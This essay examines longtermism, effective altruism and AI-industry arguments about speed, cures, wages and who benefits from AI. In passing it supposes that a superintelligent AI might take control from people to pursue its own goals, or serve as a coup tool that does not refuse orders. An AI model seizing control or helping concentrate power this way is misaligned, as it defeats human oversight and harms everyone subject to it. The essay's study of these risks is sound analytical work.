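# Longtermism and the values of technology elites: whose interests AI development serves

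## What longtermism is and how it reached the AI companies

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017, and within five years, according to *Longtermism* (Steele, 2022), the idea had moved from philosophical discussion to the headlines. Part of the interest came from the technology industry, where some founders, executives and funders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have praised longtermist books or paid for longtermist research. Many more say that their work will benefit humanity. Critics reply that longtermism flatters a small, wealthy group and excuses harm to people alive now. Longtermists answer that nearly everyone makes a serious mistake by neglecting the people of the far future.

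### The terms

MacAskill begins his argument with the example of governments storing nuclear waste and marking the sites for the sake of people who are not yet alive, which Kessler (2024) cites in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*. He argues that if those people matter, and there could be very many of them, then helping them is an important task.

Strong longtermism goes further, and Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, define it by two claims about the most important decisions people face today. The first is that any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, which begins roughly a century from now. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than before it. They imagine a philanthropist, Shivani, who could pay for poverty relief or for research on making AI safe. An ordinary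 longtermist might choose either, but a strong longtermist expects the AI research to do more good.

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, counted equally no matter who has it or when they live. If wellbeing came in units, a world of a hundred people with one unit each would be better than a world of ten people with eight units each, because its total would be 100 rather than 80.

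Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. For example, insecticide-treated bednets save a life in malarial regions for about $4,000 on average, and an effective altruist would ask whether the same money could do more good elsewhere. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill wanted a definition that people with many different moral views could endorse.

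The next term, existential risk, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A war that killed everyone would qualify, but a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not, however terrible, because humanity could recover from it. The second half of the definition also covers a future in which people live on but permanently lose the chance to develop into "posthumanity".

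Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and wellbeing. A transhumanist would welcome a drug that kept people healthy to age 200. Many transhumanists also look forward to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and to "superintelligence", AI much more capable than the best humans.

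The technology elite consists of the founders, executives, major investors and large donors who direct or fund leading technology companies. It includes Elon Musk but not a salaried engineer at one of his companies.

### Longtermism without utilitarianism

The best-known arguments for longtermism lean utilitarian, and critics often treat it as utilitarianism applied to the future. But Greaves and MacAskill write that they "do not assume consequentialism", the broader family of theories on which only outcomes make actions right or wrong. They use total utilitarianism in their calculations, then check what happens without it. Giving extra weight to the worst off, or being averse to risk, doesn't change their conclusion, because most of the work they recommend prevents catastrophes.

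The "person-affecting" view is harder for longtermists to accommodate. It holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction is at worst neutral in itself, because people who never exist lose nothing. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may then fail. They point instead to the danger that a superintelligence takes control of a long-lasting civilisation. A large population will exist whether or not that happens, so making its lives better is good on almost any theory.

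One necessary premise of the argument for longtermism is that a benefit is not worth less merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the argument would fail.

All this concerns which outcomes are best, which is separate from whether anyone has a duty to bring them about. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives an argument for such a duty based on the size of the stakes: if some options have far better effects than the rest, require little sacrifice from the agent and break no serious moral rule, then even someone who rejects consequentialism ought to take one of them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes that step because morality does not always require people to produce the most valuable outcome, according to the institute's *Summary* of his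 reply. So someone can be a longtermist without being a utilitarian, and can agree about the value of the far future without accepting an obligation to put it first.

Many people at AI companies hold neither view. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Kessler cites this as a case of longtermist influence, but extinction would kill everyone now alive, so people with no opinion about the far future also have reason to sign. Others in the industry dismiss the worry. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary, a leading critic of longtermism, describes a shift during Donald Trump's second term towards "accelerationists", who are wholly positive about AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone now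 employs more than 5,000 people, who probably don't all share a moral philosophy.

### From a mailing list to a movement

The ideas behind longtermism are older than its name. In 1988 Max More, a British immigrant to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine*, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. Many people first encountered transhumanism on its email list. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, describes the group's early outlook as clearly libertarian, though More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in its principles. In October 1997 Bostrom told the list's members that he was about to meet the philosopher David Pearce to plan a British association (Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*). The two founded the World Transhumanist Association the next year, hoping to make the subject academically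 respectable and to welcome people of any politics.

Bostrom published his paper on existential risk in 2002 and "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. The second paper argues from utilitarian premises that, because a civilisation spread through space could hold an enormous number of lives, making sure humanity eventually spreads through space matters more than doing it quickly.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, FHI helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and the forum LessWrong grew out of it. The "rationalists", who try to improve human reasoning, gathered on both sites. Their central writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

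Effective altruism took shape in the same years and partly among the same people. Toby Ord, who worked with Bostrom, had founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill. Its members pledge part of their income to charity. On 3 December 2011 seventeen people voted to name a new umbrella organisation the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill introduced the word "longtermism" in 2017. Ord published his book *The Precipice* in 2020, and MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022.

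In the usual account, effective altruists began with global poverty, influenced by a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, and some later turned to the far future. Crary herself gave this account in 2023, calling longtermism "an outgrowth of Effective Altruism" in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. In 2026 she reversed the order, arguing that longtermism began among Silicon Valley transhumanists and that effective altruism came out of their discussions. She points out that Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, four years before the vote, and that Ord was collaborating with Bostrom by 2006 and active on one of the rationalist blogs by 2009.

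Crary has a good case on the dates, since Bostrom had published the core argument eight years before effective altruism had a name. The case on geography is weaker, because Bostrom's 1997 message mentions transhumanist groups in Sweden, the Netherlands and Boston, and an Oxford institute helped launch the blog from which LessWrong grew. It also doesn't follow that effective altruism was really about AI. *A Name for a Movement?*, a participant's 2012 blog post, lists the groups that then made up the movement, including GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. All of them dealt with giving or careers. Sandberg remembers influence running in both directions.

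The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt goes further in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, alleging that the founders planned from the first day to attract donors with poverty causes and then steer them towards AI. She quotes MacAskill writing in 2012 that existential risk "dwarfed" poverty as a cause for anyone who took the arguments seriously, and Yudkowsky in 2013 describing the rest of effective altruism as useful mainly for bringing people to "the actual plot". These posts show that prominent figures ranked existential risk first very early and that some preferred to keep quiet about it in public, but the plan to deceive is Weiss-Blatt's inference. MacAskill was also describing people who start with poverty or animal suffering, hear an argument and change their minds, as one would expect if the persuasion was honest.

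### Links to the companies

DeepMind, founded in 2010, was the first company explicitly dedicated to building AGI, according to Crary. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was circulating. Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AGI for all humanity. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several ex-employees told Nolan that the founders' main reason was that they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Most of Anthropic's first staff came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, but prominent safety researchers had broken with the company by the time it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

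The donors overlap as well. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, gave money to FHI and helped found two similar bodies, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Crary reports that the Future of Life Institute received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna set up Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. According to Kessler's figures, it had distributed $480 million to causes it labelled longtermist. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied much of Anthropic's early money.

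Kessler writes that Musk gave $10 million to FHI in 2015, but this appears to be wrong. According to Sandberg's accounts, FHI received less than £1 million in private donations in total before 2016. Musk's money more likely went to the Future of Life Institute, whose first round of grants that year included $1.8 million for FHI researchers.

Sandberg's accounts also count against a cruder version of the critics' story, in which technology billionaires commissioned a philosophy to suit themselves. Up to 2016, about 60% of FHI's funding came from an Oxford school endowed by the author James Martin. Open Philanthropy's two large grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, arrived after the main ideas were in print and helped them spread. The second grant was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty at the time, though much of it stayed unspent while the faculty restricted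 hiring. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that the institute shut in April 2024, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty.

Musk gave the philosophers their most famous endorsements. Crary writes that in 2022 Musk linked to "Astronomical Waste" with the comment that it was "likely the most important paper ever written", and that he called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". Crary concludes that longtermism is the main ideology AI companies use to launder their reputations. The praise and the gifts are on record. Critics infer from them that longtermism led people to start AI companies, or that its philosophers shaped it to please donors, but both claims need more evidence than these connections. For example, a person of nearly any moral outlook could promise to benefit all humanity, so that promise alone doesn't show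 longtermist influence.

The connection with FTX was much closer. MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate, in 2012 and advised him to try "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the earnings. A decade later Bankman-Fried and his colleagues created the Future Fund for longtermist causes, with MacAskill as an adviser. Crary lists commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised. FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

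Weiss-Blatt blames Bankman-Fried's crimes on a mentality in which the ends justify the means. Crary sees them as in keeping with a movement that asks too little about where its donors' wealth comes from. The crimes make Crary's complaint hard to dismiss, because the movement's leading organisations had come to rely on a fortune they had not examined closely enough. But the crimes cannot settle whether future people matter as much as longtermists think.

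The wider dispute involves three questions. The first is whether "benefit" means relief for people who are suffering now or total wellbeing across a future that may hold vastly more people than the present. The second is who receives the benefit, and whether founders and investors gain while others are left worse off. The third is who gets to decide, when a few companies and their funders are making choices that will affect everyone.

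## The longtermist case for putting AI first

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill bases the case for longtermism on three claims: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make their lives go better. He doesn't think these claims are particularly controversial. Most of the disagreement begins when people put numbers on them. To extend the case to AI, longtermists add that AI is among the biggest ways anyone can now influence how future people's lives will go.

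### From future people to AI

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, counts future people equally, which means not discounting benefits because they come later. Greaves and MacAskill say that moral philosophers almost universally agree with this. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academics with expertise on discounting, 38% agreed that wellbeing should count the same whenever it occurs. Some philosophers think people are allowed to favour their own contemporaries, much as parents are allowed to favour their own children. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this would outweigh the number of people still to come.

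That number could be enormous. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. If humanity lasts that long, with ten billion people born each century, about a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) people have yet to live. If people settle the Solar System, the estimate rises to 10²⁷, and if they settle the Milky Way, to 10³⁶. Conscious computer programs, if they are possible, would raise all these figures.

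Nobody knows which future will happen, so Greaves and MacAskill weight each possible population by its probability and add up the results. The largest futures dominate the total. A 50% chance that humanity soon dies out only halves it, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies it by a hundred. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ expected future people. They also run their calculations with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which assumes that nobody ever leaves Earth and that digital minds never exist.

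It is harder to show that anyone can help these people, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in "persistent states", conditions that would last a very long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would not evolve a second time. Making extinction slightly less likely this century therefore has a lasting effect, and some ways of doing so are ordinary, such as tracking asteroids. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that tracked over 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide near Earth's orbit.

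Superintelligent AI could bring about lasting states of the world in which humanity, or something descended from it, survives. An AI might take control from people to pursue its own goals, or an authoritarian government might build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died, the public rebelled or the army changed sides. AI police and soldiers could prevent rebellions and coups, and a dying ruler could hand power to an AI programmed with the ruler's goals. Such an AI could copy itself indefinitely, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does.

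### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumes that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power a computer performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious can instead assume ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

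Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though on these numbers bringing space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. If the stars stayed usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of the total. That is the same expected loss as an extra percentage point of risk that humanity never settles space. Because the real period is longer, Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

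At that exchange rate, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, provided the pause created no new dangers. Bostrom writes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". Anyone who cites the lives lost per second as a reason to build AI faster leaves out his conclusion that reducing this risk matters more than speed.

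Toby Ord reaches a similar view with a different argument. He makes it in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection by supporters and critics of longtermism edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), and explains it in a *Summary thread* about the book. He draws the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve. Reaching every milestone a year early moves the curve one year to the left, and the gain doesn't grow with the length of the future. Preventing extinction saves all of the remaining area. If faster progress also brings humanity's end a year closer, Ord finds that it does harm overall.

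In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) see a stronger case for speed. Because the universe is expanding, the number of galaxies a civilisation could ever reach falls every year, so a late start would permanently reduce what humanity could achieve. They also say that Bostrom gave only a minimal argument for caring more about whether humanity settles space than about when.

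The preference for safety depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone who counts only living people has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before technology can save them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models this trade-off and finds that if superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it makes the average living person better off unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully.

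In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads this as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't overturn his earlier result. But it is a problem for critics who blame longtermism for recklessness with AI, because a policy that considered only people now alive could accept far more risk than a longtermist one, at least if AI could extend their lives that much.

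### Lives per $100

Greaves and MacAskill defend their claim about value by comparing what the same money would achieve in the near and the far future. At about $4,000 per life, $100 spent on malaria nets saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as roughly the most near-term good that $100 can do, partly because Open Philanthropy had searched hard for a better way to help people and struggled to find one.

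For AI safety, they start with expert opinion, which tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1% to 10%, but cautiously assume 0.1% over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut this risk by at least a hundredth, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Since $1 billion is ten million times $100, each $100 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With 10²⁴ people at stake, that is as valuable as saving a trillion lives. They make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids.

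| Use of $100 | Lives saved, main estimate (10²⁴ future people) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only one of the three that beats malaria nets in every column, and even in the last it does so by a factor of 4,000. It also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending reduces the risk from AI, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They also work out what it would take for nets to save more lives per dollar. With the restricted population, a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, and spending that removes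 only 0.001% of that risk, AI safety saves 0.001 lives per $100. They think it unreasonable to hold all three assumptions at once, but they accept that this is contentious and list their cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case.

The table also uses "saving a life" in two senses. A net protects a child who would otherwise have died, while many of the people counted as saved by AI safety would otherwise never have existed. Adding them to the same total makes sense only if each new happy life counts as a gain, as it does in total utilitarianism.

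Readers who distrust every project in the table could still accept the claim about value. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for research into which projects work, or investing the money until a good opportunity appears. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later Boston's gift had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

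### From value to duty

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people have a duty to make small sacrifices when the stakes are high. They point to wartime, when people plausibly lose their usual freedom to consume luxuries, live with their families or even avoid serious danger. A donor who switches from one charity to another, or a graduate who trains in AI safety instead of development economics, gives up much less.

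Some philosophers object that small benefits to each of an enormous number of people can't add up to an obligation. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One more soldier makes only a tiny difference to each other person, yet the Briton may still have a duty to enlist. They concede that the comparison is weakened because the soldier isn't passing over many identifiable people whom he could save instead. A donor who chooses AI research over malaria nets is arguably passing over such people, and this is the hardest part of the duty to accept.

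Another objection is that today's choices affect who will be born, so a bad policy may not make any particular future person worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who will be born, and governments clearly still have a duty to limit climate change.

The duty to benefit the future does not permit every means of doing so. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would not justify the guillotine even if the French Revolution made the world more democratic in the long run, because rules against such acts are absolute or close to it, and because France could have become a democracy without the Terror. By the same reasoning, Bankman-Fried's fraud would have been wrong even if he had given all the money to AI safety.

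### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument for longtermism supports a view they call minimal longtermism, which is much more modest than the reorganisation of society around the far future that many people take the argument to demand. On this view, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology, such as AI and engineered viruses. Shifting less than 2% of world economic output might be enough. Beyond that point, the best remaining longtermist projects might do no more good than malaria nets.

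Expansive longtermists believe the far future should be the main consideration in nearly every decision nearly anyone makes, and that this will stay true for decades even if people devote more than half of world output to improving it. These decisions would include what to eat for breakfast, since a cheaper breakfast leaves more money to save and a nutritious one makes for a more productive morning. Either could slightly change the rate of economic growth, which might have some small effect on the far future. They also believe there are many ways to improve the far future, from settling space to reforming political institutions.

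Greaves and Tarsney accept that the expansive view may be true but find the arguments for it much more speculative. They see some promise in long-term investment funds and space settlement. They are very uncertain about efforts to permanently improve values and institutions, because people have pushed these in competing directions for thousands of years and nothing obvious would make an improvement last.

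The distinction matters for the charge that longtermists would sacrifice the present, because only the expansive view could call for spending anything like 80% of world output on the far future, which would leave people alive today much worse off. The minimal view still isn't trivial, since 2% of world output is more than $2 trillion a year. But if the minimal view is right, the name "longtermism" overstates what is only a belief that governments and donors should spend more on preventing a few kinds of disaster.

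### MacAskill's proposals for the age of AGI

The calculation for AI safety estimates what an additional $100 would achieve, so it depends on how much others already spend. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on the area, and that it spent under $30 million a year on it. The field has since grown a great deal. MacAskill (2025) reports in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that a safety researcher at some employers could start on about $1 million a year, including shares.

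He proposes that effective altruists take on the wider task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well, and he thinks an extra person will generally do more good in the neglected parts of that task than in technical safety research. One of these is the concentration of power, including the danger that a small group uses AI to stage a coup. Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in an ordinary coup, and AI systems might not. Another is the welfare of AIs themselves. If they can be conscious they may come to outnumber people, and their owners could mistreat them on a vast scale. (Some utilitarians add that digital minds might have much better lives than ours.)

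MacAskill would like about 15% of effective altruists to work mainly on causes outside the movement's traditional ones now, and 30% or more later. He would keep existing work on global health, animal welfare, AI safety and pandemics. He admits that few organisations in the new areas are ready to hire, so most people would have to start in other careers and move later.

These proposals depart from Bostrom. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against making the reduction of existential risk the only priority. That rule would make sense if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, because then only avoiding the worthless ones would matter. But humanity could survive for a million years under a hereditary oligarchy in which most people have tolerable lives, and a freer society might be far better. MacAskill's *Should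 we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, written for Forethought, the research group where he now works, suggests that humanity, if it survives, will probably get only a small fraction of the value it could have had. His *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) puts work on improving futures in which humanity survives "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on survival.

Greaves and Tarsney's doubt applies here because better institutions may not last. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, by MacAskill and Assadi, answers that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become permanent in the coming century, and that people alive now can influence which ones do. The doubt still stands unless AI makes a regime permanent, which earlier reformers had no way to do.

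Some of this work overlaps with what critics of the technology elite say. In an interview summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill worries that a handful of people inside AI companies set the dispositions of systems that talk with millions of people every day about politics, ethics and their personal lives. He also does not offer his own blueprint for how people and advanced AI could live together ethically. When he raised the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, he admitted, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

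### People without a vote

Longtermists answer the charge of elitism by arguing that future people have less power than any group now alive. They can't vote, strike, sue or spend money, and no politician loses office for harming them. *The case for longtermism* (MacAskill, 2024) holds that they deserve consideration all the same. Billionaires who cared only about themselves would have no reason to help people who will be born after their deaths and can never repay them. On this view, ignoring the future serves the interests of people alive today, and they mostly do ignore it.

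Some evidence links concern for future people with concern for outsiders in general. In experiments described in the *Summary thread*, Stefan Schubert and three colleagues asked Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one for whoever in the world needed the money most. The further in the future the recipients would live, the more the participants favoured the global charity. People who put compatriots before foreigners were also more likely to put the living before future generations. These findings count against the idea that caring about the far future is naturally clannish, though they don't show why particular founders or investors fund longtermist causes.

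The answer defends the principle better than it defends the people who act on it. Women who campaigned for the vote could contradict the men who claimed to represent them, but future people can't correct a donor or a company that misjudges what they need. Working on their behalf can also pay well. In the post that mentions million-dollar salaries, MacAskill also predicts billions of dollars in new donations as AI companies rise in value, so the movement that wants to restrain those companies stands to gain financially from their success.

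Preventing extinction would also protect everyone alive now, and Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures allow a rough estimate of that benefit. Spending $1 billion to lower the risk that AI kills everyone by one in 100,000 would save, on average, 80,000 of today's eight billion people. That is 0.008 lives per $100, about a third as many as malaria nets save. If the risk is 1%, the bottom of the experts' range, AI safety would save 0.08 lives per $100, about three times as many as nets. These estimates use assumptions favorable to AI safety, because some catastrophes would leave survivors and others would come after many of today's people had died. Still, someone who thinks the danger is near and well above 1% has reason to put AI safety first even if they give no weight to future people.

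## The case that faster AI benefits everyone

Many AI executives and investors defend their work by its benefits to people alive now, without mentioning the far future. They expect AI to bring cures, cheap expertise and economic growth, and some conclude that any delay means more deaths and lower incomes. The best-known statements of this case are *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) by Altman, who runs OpenAI. The three men disagree about regulation and about whether the gains will reach poor people without deliberate effort.

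### Cures and the cost of delay

Amodei gives the most detailed version of this argument. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. One example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei infers that more talent would have produced the tool sooner, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

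Amodei expects powerful AI to advance biology as far in 5 to 10 years as it would otherwise advance in 50 to 100. He guesses that this would bring reliable treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up because cells take time to grow and some experiments must wait for the results of others. He is less worried about clinical trials, which are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked well, in nine months.

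If this is even partly right, delaying AI could lead to many preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it a year later would mean six million more deaths. Altman applied similar reasoning to computing power in a September 2025 post. He supposed that 10 gigawatts might be enough either to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and wrote that no one wants to make that choice, "so let's go build". Andreessen goes furthest, calling deaths that happen because AI was slowed down "a form of murder".

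"Murder" is an odd word for this. If malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, anyone who spends that much on a holiday would be a murderer too. Andreessen also counts only the lives AI would save. If AI might kill people, releasing it too early could cause deaths as well, and someone has to compare that risk with the risk of delay. Amodei takes both risks seriously, and says he talks so much about the dangers of AI because they are the only obstacle to a very good future.

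A government could also try to slow the most powerful general systems while leaving specialized medical AI alone, but this would delay most of the cures if Amodei is right that the big gains need general AI. His forecast depends on AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing methods and running experiments. AlphaFold, a specialized system that won its creators a Nobel Prize, only predicts the shapes of proteins.

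Faster invention helps only the people the inventions reach. Malaria nets are cheap and have existed for decades, but people still die for lack of them. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. The obstacles to the rest include poverty, corruption and weak institutions, which he is less confident AI can overcome.

### Why users might get most of the value

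The economic argument is that competition passes most of the value of AI products to customers. Suppose an AI company sells legal advice worth $500 to a customer and charges $400 because nobody else offers it. Rivals then copy the product, and the price falls to $20. The customer is now $480 better off instead of $100, and the company that had the idea gets at most $20 of the $500. Andreessen adds that every fall in prices works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product.

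Altman wrote in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. OpenAI's price per token, the small chunk of text AI companies bill by, fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. He thinks AI may turn out like the transistor, which is in almost everything, though few people think about who makes it.

Andreessen takes his general estimate from the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. Andreessen concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". *Who Gains from Innovation?* (NBER, 2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains how Nordhaus reached his figure. He looked at the profits innovators make beyond the normal return on investment and risk. In his model, these profits depend on how fast innovation raises productivity, what fraction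 of the gain the innovator captures in the first year, and how quickly that fraction shrinks as patents expire and rivals catch up. For American nonfarm businesses between 1948 and 2001, he estimated that innovators captured 7% of the gain in the first year and that their share then shrank by 20% a year. It would be below 1% by the tenth year, while the public continued to benefit. Over the whole life of an innovation, the innovator's share came to about 2.2%.

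Andreessen reports the 2% figure correctly but relies on it too heavily. It is an average, and industries vary widely. People who improve weather forecasting earn almost nothing from it because the knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains. AI will be more like forecasting if competitors can quickly match the best systems, and more like drugs if only a few companies can afford to build them. Even at 2%, an innovation worth $10 trillion would bring its makers $200 billion on top of the ordinary return on their investment.

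The other 98% doesn't necessarily go to ordinary people either. A firm that uses AI to replace half its staff is one of the users in this calculation, and the money it saves counts as a benefit to society even if its owners keep all of it. Customers get a share once the firm's competitors force it to cut prices, but the former employees may get very little.

Nordhaus also applied his estimate to the technology boom of the late 1990s. The value of "New Economy" firms rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the value they created. On his figures, the rise should have been about $400 billion. Investors who pay high prices for AI companies today are likewise expecting AI to create enormous value, counting on the companies to keep much more than 2% of it, or paying too much.

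### Whether wages follow

Andreessen argues that technology raises wages as well as lowering prices, which matters because cheap goods are little help to people who have lost their income. He reasons that markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds, and that technology makes workers more productive. He says 300 years of history prove this.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson dispute this in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). Technology can raise the average worker's output without making an additional worker any more valuable. If a call centre with 100 staff buys software that lets ten people handle all the calls, output per worker rises tenfold, but the manager has no reason to hire an eleventh person or pay the ten any more. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages rise broadly only when technology also makes additional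 workers more valuable, often by creating new tasks, and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

Their examples include Britain's Industrial Revolution. From the late eighteenth century, machines let each worker produce far more cloth, yet for decades most workers' real wages barely rose, and many worked longer hours in worse conditions. Handloom weavers, once well paid, lost most of their income. Wages began to rise steadily only towards the middle of the nineteenth century. By then, railways and new industries were creating jobs that needed new skills, and trade unions and wider voting rights later helped workers claim a larger share of the gains.

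Believers in fast progress can reply that British workers eventually became far richer, and that banning the power loom would have kept their grandchildren poor. Acemoglu and Johnson don't deny the long-run gains, but a weaver who lost his trade in 1810 might not have lived to see them. If Amodei is right that AI will squeeze decades of change into a few years, workers and governments will also have less time to adjust than the Victorians had.

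Andreessen's other answer is comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Similarly, he argues, people will have work even if machines do everything better, and since human wants are infinite, job growth "can continue forever". Comparative advantage means people would have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee them a living wage. If AI can do the secretary's work for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same work.

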